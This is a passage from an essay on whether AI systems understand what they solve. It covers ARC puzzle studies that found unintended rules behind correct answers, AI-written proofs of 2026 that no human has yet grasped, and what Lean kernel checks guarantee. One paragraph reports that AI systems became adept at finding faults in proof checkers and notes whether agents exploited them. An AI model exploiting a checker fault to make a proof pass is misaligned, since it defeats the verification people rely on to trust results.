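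### Whether models find the intended rule

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, is a set of coloured-grid puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. The solver sees a few grids before and after a change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. Chollet intended the puzzles to test general reasoning with simple ideas such as objects and counting.

Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute asked whether models that solve such puzzles use the rules the designers intended. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), Beger, Yi and colleagues gave three models 480 simple puzzles and asked each model for its rule as well as its answer. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro instead sorted the shapes by size, then by the code number for their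 colour, and removed the first two. This rule fitted all the examples but gave the wrong answer on the test grid. In another puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle, and Claude Sonnet 4 got it right by picking the second-lowest of the rarest code numbers.

When OpenAI's o3 received the grids as numbers and could run code, it solved 76% of the puzzles, compared with 73% for people. For about 27% of its correct answers, o3 gave a rule that was unintended or wrong. People did so for about 7%, but Beger and colleagues could not classify another 19% of people's rules. People also saw pictures, so they could not use the numbers as a shortcut. When o3 received pictures, it solved only 29% of the puzzles but stated the intended rule for 40%. Accuracy therefore overestimated o3's grasp of the rules when the grids were numbers and underestimated it when they were pictures.

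An unintended rule is not always a mistake. Many rules can fit a few examples, just as both a line and a curve can fit three pressure readings. The order of the code numbers was a real pattern in what Gemini received. But a rule that relies on code numbers stops working if someone reassigns them, while "remove the top and bottom objects" still works.

*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026), a later study, tested five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on five other uses of each rule. The models had to write the rule as a program, judge whether new pairs of grids followed it, invent a pair, repair a faulty pair, and work backwards from a result. They passed all five tests on 21 to 58% of Chollet's puzzles, 25 to 52 percentage points below their scores on the ordinary task. On 50 new puzzles, the range was 1 to 8%.

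Part of the drop is arithmetic, because a model with an independent 85% chance of passing each task would pass all five only 44% of the time. Most of the models also had little time to reason. The researchers did not give people the same five tasks, so nobody knows how large the drop would be for humans.

The models sometimes wrote a correct program and then gave an answer that contradicted it. When a model had written a correct program but answered wrongly, its answer contradicted the program 79% of the time. This figure doesn't show how often models contradict themselves, because a wrong answer will nearly always contradict a correct program.

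Mondorf and colleagues found similar inconsistency in models that anyone can download. The best model solved 63% of test grids. It solved at least one of the ten grids in 93% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23%. It did well on puzzles about the centre of a grid and badly on those that required comparing or counting objects.

The strongest models have since improved quickly. ARC-AGI-3, the set of games that Astra played, came out in March 2026. That spring, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both scored below 1%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found that they often understood what a single action did but formed a false picture of the game as a whole. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning between moves. It used fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC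 Prize 2026* that Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% in the second kind of set-up. The winner of a separate contest on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the grid puzzles, scored 91%, up from 24% a year earlier.

Scoring a game does not involve comparing the model's rules with the designers', so these results don't directly answer the question Mitchell's group asked. But a player who has to discover the rules and then use them on level after level is less likely to succeed through a lucky shortcut than one who fills in a single grid. The games are still much simpler than most of nature. Buntz (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* that ARC Prize itself notes that the games are limited in scope and that the same action always has the same effect.

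### Whether transfer is a fair test

People often fail to use a rule they understand in a new case, although all these tests assume that they can. In the early 1980s, the psychologists Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak had students read a story about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along different roads. They then asked the students how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays that, at full strength, would also destroy healthy tissue. The answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Only about 30% found the answer unprompted, but about 75% did after a hint that the story might help. Many students had therefore understood the story well enough to use it but did not think of it without the hint. Gentner also notes that people often fail to recall useful analogies.

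Failure can also come from the test conditions. OpenAI tripled GPT-5.6's score on ARC-AGI-3 by changing two settings, one of which let the model keep its earlier reasoning (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). A fair examiner would therefore give hints and notes before concluding that a person or a model doesn't understand.

Success on a new case is good evidence of understanding only if a shallower rule would give a different answer. It also helps to include cases where the analogy fails. Suppose a student has noticed that the critical ratio is about 0.29 for argon, nitrogen and oxygen, and uses it to estimate the critical volumes of methane and water from their critical temperatures and pressures. She gets 0.100 litres per mole for methane, where the measured value is 0.099, and 0.071 for water, where the measured value is 0.056. A student who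 knows why the law holds would have doubted the water estimate before seeing the measurement, because water molecules attract each other much more strongly in some directions than in others.

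## Whether a derivation that no one follows gives understanding

A student who doubts the water estimate has followed someone's argument about the forces between molecules. Mathematicians now have proofs of famous theorems that nobody has followed in this way. Unlike Balmer, who had a formula without a derivation, they have the derivation, and a computer may have checked every step, but few people, if any, grasp it.

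### The four-colour theorem

The problem is older than AI. The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that regions sharing a border have different colours. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it with a computer. If the theorem were false, there would be a smallest map that needs five colours. Appel and Haken listed well over a thousand arrangements of regions and showed that any such map must contain at least one of them. The computer ruled out each arrangement by showing that a map containing it could be made smaller and still need five colours. Mathematicians could follow this plan but could not work through all the cases by hand.

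The proof was controversial. The geometer William Thurston thought the controversy had little to do with doubts about the proof's correctness and instead reflected "a continuing desire for human understanding of a proof" (quoted in Avigad 2026, *Mathematical Understanding*). For Thurston, mathematicians make progress when they find ways for people to understand and think about mathematics. He compared the case to beginners who print the first 10,000 primes and find that they didn't really want the list.

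Some mathematicians did worry about errors, so Thurston's account is incomplete. Georges Gonthier removed most of that worry in 2005 with a version of the proof that a proof-checking program verified step by step. But people are still looking for a short explanation of why four colours are enough, which suggests that Thurston was largely right.

### Proofs that explain and proofs that only establish

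A proof can also be short and leave its readers puzzled. Avigad's example begins with two numbers that are each a sum of two squares, 5 = 2² + 1² and 13 = 3² + 2². Their product, 65, is also a sum of two squares, and the same is true of any two such numbers. School algebra proves it:

(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)²

Anyone can multiply out both sides and see that they agree, but the right-hand side seems to come from nowhere.

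Another proof uses numbers of the form a + bi, where i is a square root of −1. The norm of such a number is a² + b², the product of a + bi and a − bi. Since −i is also a square root of −1, replacing i with −i throughout a correct multiplication leaves it correct. It follows in a line or two that the norm of a product is the product of the norms. For example, 2 + i has norm 5 and 3 + 2i has norm 13. Multiplying 2 + i by 3 + 2i gives 4 + 7i, whose norm is 4² + 7² = 65. Using 3 − 2i instead gives 8 − i, whose norm is 8² + 1² = 65.

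The philosopher Mark Steiner proposed in 1978 that an explanatory proof depends on a property that characterises the things in the theorem, so that people can see how the theorem would change if the property did. The proof with norms does well by this standard. If we replace the square root of −1 with a square root of −2, the same reasoning shows that a product of two numbers of the form x² + 2y² also has that form. For example, 3 = 1² + 2 × 1² and 11 = 3² + 2 × 1², and their product is 33 = 1² + 2 × 4². Someone who had only multiplied out the brackets would have to guess a new identity. Avigad adds that mathematicians also value proofs for being simple, general or deep.

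Avigad proposes that understanding mathematics means having the abilities that successful reasoning requires. A person who understands a proof can justify each step, and could also find the proof or others like it. The French mathematician Henri Poincaré had similarly observed in 1908 that most people who check every step of a proof still want to know why the steps come in that order, and don't think they have understood the proof until they know.

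This is a version of the use view. Avigad deliberately leaves open whether the abilities belong to a student, a research community or a neural network. He also accepts that the list of abilities will be vague and change with the context, because the way people talk about understanding does too. He thinks mathematicians come to trust a proof by understanding it, not by checking it formally.

### The proofs of 2026

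In 2026 people often trusted a proof before they understood it. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 AI-written papers on 372 open problems. One of them proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which is about puzzles whose rules each link two unknowns, so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. Roughly, the conjecture is that it is as hard as any problem in a large class called NP to distinguish puzzles in which nearly all the rules can hold at once from those in which hardly any can. The proof has a consequence for the problem of splitting a network's members into two groups with as many links as possible between the groups. A method from the 1990s always gets at least 87.8% of the best possible number, and mathematicians now know that guaranteeing anything better is as hard as any problem in NP.

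The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote the next day, in *The Mathocalypse*, that apparently almost none of these proofs had yet been understood by any human. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for as long as he had known her, told him that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". A code here is a way of writing a message with so much redundancy that a few random checks can show whether it is genuine. This was only her first reaction, but as an expert she recognised that the code was not one people in the field had been using. She found the paper impossible to read without AI. When she asked OpenAI's model Astra what the noise test achieves, it had to combine claims from all over the paper.

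Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, catalogues the new tools in 38 of the results. According to the catalogue, the proof of the conjecture adds noise that hardly ever changes the output of the intended decoder, but that a broad class of linear rules will detect. A known theorem then applies without changes. Xie relied on AI readings of the papers, so this description of the tool doesn't show that anyone understands why it works. Still, people can evidently use part of a proof before anyone understands the whole. Xie, who calls a proof "a store of methods", reports taking a lemma from a paper about circuits three layers deep and using it to get a new bound for circuits of any fixed depth.

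The most famous of these results came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis concerns how evenly the primes are spread. If each number x had a 1/ln(x) chance of being prime, there should be about 78,630 primes below a million, and there are 78,498. The difference is about 130, well below the square root of a million, which is 1,000. The hypothesis implies that such differences never grow much faster than the square root. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), also by Aaronson, reports that the proof is 17.4 million lines of computer code long. A person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 20 months to finish it.

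McBurnett (2026) reports in *After the heroes* that no human has read the proof through, and quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

### What a Lean check guarantees

Alpöge's proof is in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. The theorem is one piece of code and the proof is another, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step of the proof follows from the rules of logic. If the kernel accepts the proof, the statement in the code is true unless the kernel has a fault.

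That depends on the code stating the right theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem written as the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the claim is false. Lean accepts the statement, but no proof of it would pass the check. A slip that made the statement too easy to prove would do more harm. If the statement covered only n = 3, for instance, a proof could pass the check but would establish only a case that mathematicians have known since the eighteenth century.

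For some theorems, just finding out what the code states is a big job. The classification of finite simple groups, a list of the building blocks of all finite symmetries, now has an AI-written Lean proof whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena reports not having met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the exceptional groups on the list. The best evidence that these definitions are right is that the proof works.

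About 45% of OpenAI's 722 papers came with some Lean code. Of the 290 results with code, Xena counts about 38 for which the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. One is the paper on Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960. Its code proves only a corollary, and OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. OpenAI soon withdrew three papers, none of which had Lean code, because of a sign error. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that another 14 proofs had needed repairs by 10 October, which they consider normal for research at this level.

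The kernel can also have faults, and in 2026 AI systems became very good at finding them. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (Leonardo de Moura, 2026) describes how Lean's developers responded by adding four independent checkers. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under Joachim Breitner's close supervision, along with a proof that con-leche never accepts a contradiction. Breitner's *Riemann con leche* (2026) recounts how people used it when they rushed to check the Riemann proof. He has not seen an AI agent exploit a fault in Lean unless someone asked it to.

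None of this requires a person to know why a proof works, as one group showed before the AI proofs. In 2020 the mathematician Peter Scholze asked for a formal check of a theorem whose proof he found so hard that he still had small doubts about it. De Moura says that the team led by Johan Commelin verified and even simplified the proof without fully understanding it. But Scholze described Lean as an assistant for finding a way through the "thick jungle" of the argument. So a checker can also help someone trying to understand a proof, by letting them change a step and immediately see whether the rest still holds.

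### An expert reads a proof in his own field

Henry Yuen, a computer scientist, spent years on a problem about games in which two players cooperate but can't talk to each other. The problem is how quickly their chance of winning every copy of a game falls as they play more copies at once, if they share quantum particles. In 2016 he proved that the chance falls at least as fast as an inverse power of n, the number of copies. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI model proved that it falls exponentially. With 100 copies, a chance that falls as 1/n is 1 in 100, while one that falls as 0.9ⁿ is about 1 in 38,000.

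Yuen (2026), in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, assumes that the proof is correct and says that he doesn't understand it yet. He still learned from a first reading that it begins where his own paper stopped and gets past the limits of his method with techniques that specialists in another field probably know. He could also identify the decisive step, which the new paper introduces in its fourth section as if it were obvious.

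He guesses that he could check all the calculations in an afternoon, but he would still not know why anyone would have tried this approach, whether it belongs to some wider theory or what else it could prove. He spent about an hour asking ChatGPT questions like these and found the results frustrating. He writes that the Lean version "doesn't give me any understanding". This was his view within days of seeing the paper, and he expected to understand more with time.

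### How people came to understand the Komlós proof

For at least one AI proof, that happened within weeks. The Komlós conjecture, which dates from the early 1980s, is about lists of arrows of length at most 1, in a space with any number of dimensions. It states that you can always put a plus or minus sign in front of each arrow so that every coordinate of the sum stays between −C and C, where C is a constant that doesn't depend on the number of arrows or dimensions. In one dimension this is easy, because you can always choose the sign that pulls the running total back towards zero. It is harder in many dimensions because each sign has to suit all the coordinates at once.

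In September 2026 an AI agent called Odin, which Guo, Fang and Lu had prompted, proved the conjecture with a C of about 7.5. The proof was technical. Karingula and Lovett (2026), in *An elementary proof of the Komlós conjecture*, simplified it to need only basic calculus and probability, though with a larger C of 36. Hollom (2026), in *Proving the Komlós conjecture slowly*, then rewrote their proof to show how someone might have thought of it. Hollom goes through the argument three times in increasing detail and includes a simpler version that fails, to show why the real construction must be more complicated.

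The main idea is to picture a cloud of mass inside a box, with its centre of mass at zero. If the centre can be moved by each arrow in turn, forwards or backwards, while the cloud stays in the box, the centre ends up at a signed sum of all the arrows. That sum must lie in the box, as the conjecture claims. To move the centre by one arrow, each piece of mass may jump five arrow-lengths forwards or backwards.

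Every move distorts the cloud and makes the next one harder, so the proof does all the preparation first. For each arrow, it sets aside almost half of the mass in places from which that mass can safely jump either way. It then makes the moves in reverse order. In each move, slightly more than half of the mass may go the wrong way, which shifts the centre by at most a little over 2.5 arrow-lengths. The centre has to end up exactly one arrow-length from where it started, in either direction, so it is never much more than 1.5 arrow-lengths from a suitable place. The reserved mass can shift it by almost 2.5, which is enough to bring it there.

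A reader who has followed this can explain why the proof works and where it might fail. For example, if only a tenth of the mass were free to jump either way, it could shift the centre by just 0.5, and the argument would fail. A Lean check of a proof shows its users neither why the proof works nor where it might fail.

The value of C got worse as the proof got clearer, rising from about 7.5 in the original to about 31 in Hollom's version. Others found that most of the complicated techniques in the original are unnecessary if a larger constant is acceptable. So people learned which parts of the proof are needed to prove the conjecture and which only improve the constant, much as Strevens's procedure removes details that make no difference.

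Hollom notes that all the proofs in the paper were first found with AI's help. Hollom also used AI tools to understand and simplify them, but wrote the explanation personally "after understanding the material fully". There are other signs that people can catch up. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that mathematicians substantially improved an AI result on Paul Erdős's unit distance problem within weeks of its release in May. Human experts had also unpacked the AI proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis by the time the magazine published *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). The full proof may take much longer, and Aaronson expects it to take years.

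### A formula for gluons

Like Balmer, an AI system guessed a physics formula before anyone had derived it. Gluons are the particles that hold quarks together inside protons. To predict what happens when gluons collide, physicists calculate a number called an amplitude, and the calculation becomes much longer with every extra gluon. In early 2026 a group of physicists worked out some amplitudes for up to six gluons by hand. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro simplified the results and guessed a formula for any number of gluons.

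The physicists report in their preprint, which members of the Lean community (2026) quoted and discussed, that a new internal OpenAI model then proved the formula. The physicists checked the solution by hand with a standard method that builds each amplitude from those with fewer gluons. They also confirmed something that is not evident from looking at the formula, which is that it meets several conditions any correct amplitude must satisfy, such as behaving in a particular way as one gluon's energy approaches zero.

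Bohr derived Balmer's formula 28 years after it was published, and he had to propose something new about atoms to do so. The gluon formula already had a proof when it was published, and it follows from a theory that physicists had used for decades, so the proof showed them what their theory implies and did not reveal a new cause. This proof is a better case for the derivation view than the Riemann proof, because physicists could check it themselves. They know that the formula holds and which theory it comes from, even though they did not think of it.

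### Knowing that a theorem is true without knowing why

The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has to be something people can share, understand and gain insight from. By that definition, the 17.4 million lines of Lean are not yet a proof. This is partly a dispute about the word "proof", since the code establishes that the hypothesis is true whatever people call the code. Aaronson and Buzzard accept the philosophers' underlying point that nobody has gained much insight from the code.

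Supporters of the derivation view can agree, provided that they require a person to grasp the derivation, as Strevens does. Hempel's conditions would not be enough, because the Lean code's conclusion follows from true premises, and anyone who applied his conditions here would have to count the code as an explanation. Hempel himself wrote about events and laws of nature rather than pure mathematics. Yuen's case is a further difficulty, because if he can check every line in an afternoon and still not understand the proof, grasping a derivation must involve more than following it. The natural candidates are knowing why someone would try each step and being able to use the idea elsewhere. Both are abilities, so the derivation view would then be close to Avigad's.

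The use view needs an account of which abilities count. Mathematicians had proved many results of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then ...", and on 20 November they could drop the "if" from all of them without knowing anything about the proof. Being able to use a theorem is therefore not the same as understanding why it is true. The abilities that Yuen lacked concern the proof's ideas. By Avigad's standard, the AI systems that found these proofs have at least some of these abilities, because they can discover proofs. The paper on the Unique Games Conjecture suggests that making a proof clear to others is a separate ability, which the model either lacked or did not use.

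These cases strengthen the prediction view. Applied to mathematics, it is the view that what matters is knowing which statements are true, and a Lean check settles that more firmly than any test on new data could. The critics' reply that people need to understand one result to find the next is harder to maintain now that Odin has found both the first proof of the Komlós conjecture and, when its users asked for one, a fast method for choosing the signs. Thurston could still answer that mathematicians want understanding for its own sake. New theorems could not refute that, because it is a claim about what mathematics is for.

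There is also the practical reply that only a person or a system that understands what a theorem is about can tell whether its formal statement is the right one. The kernel will check a proof of any statement it receives. For example, someone has to know that a line of code about natural numbers allows zero, and that Fermat's theorem does not.
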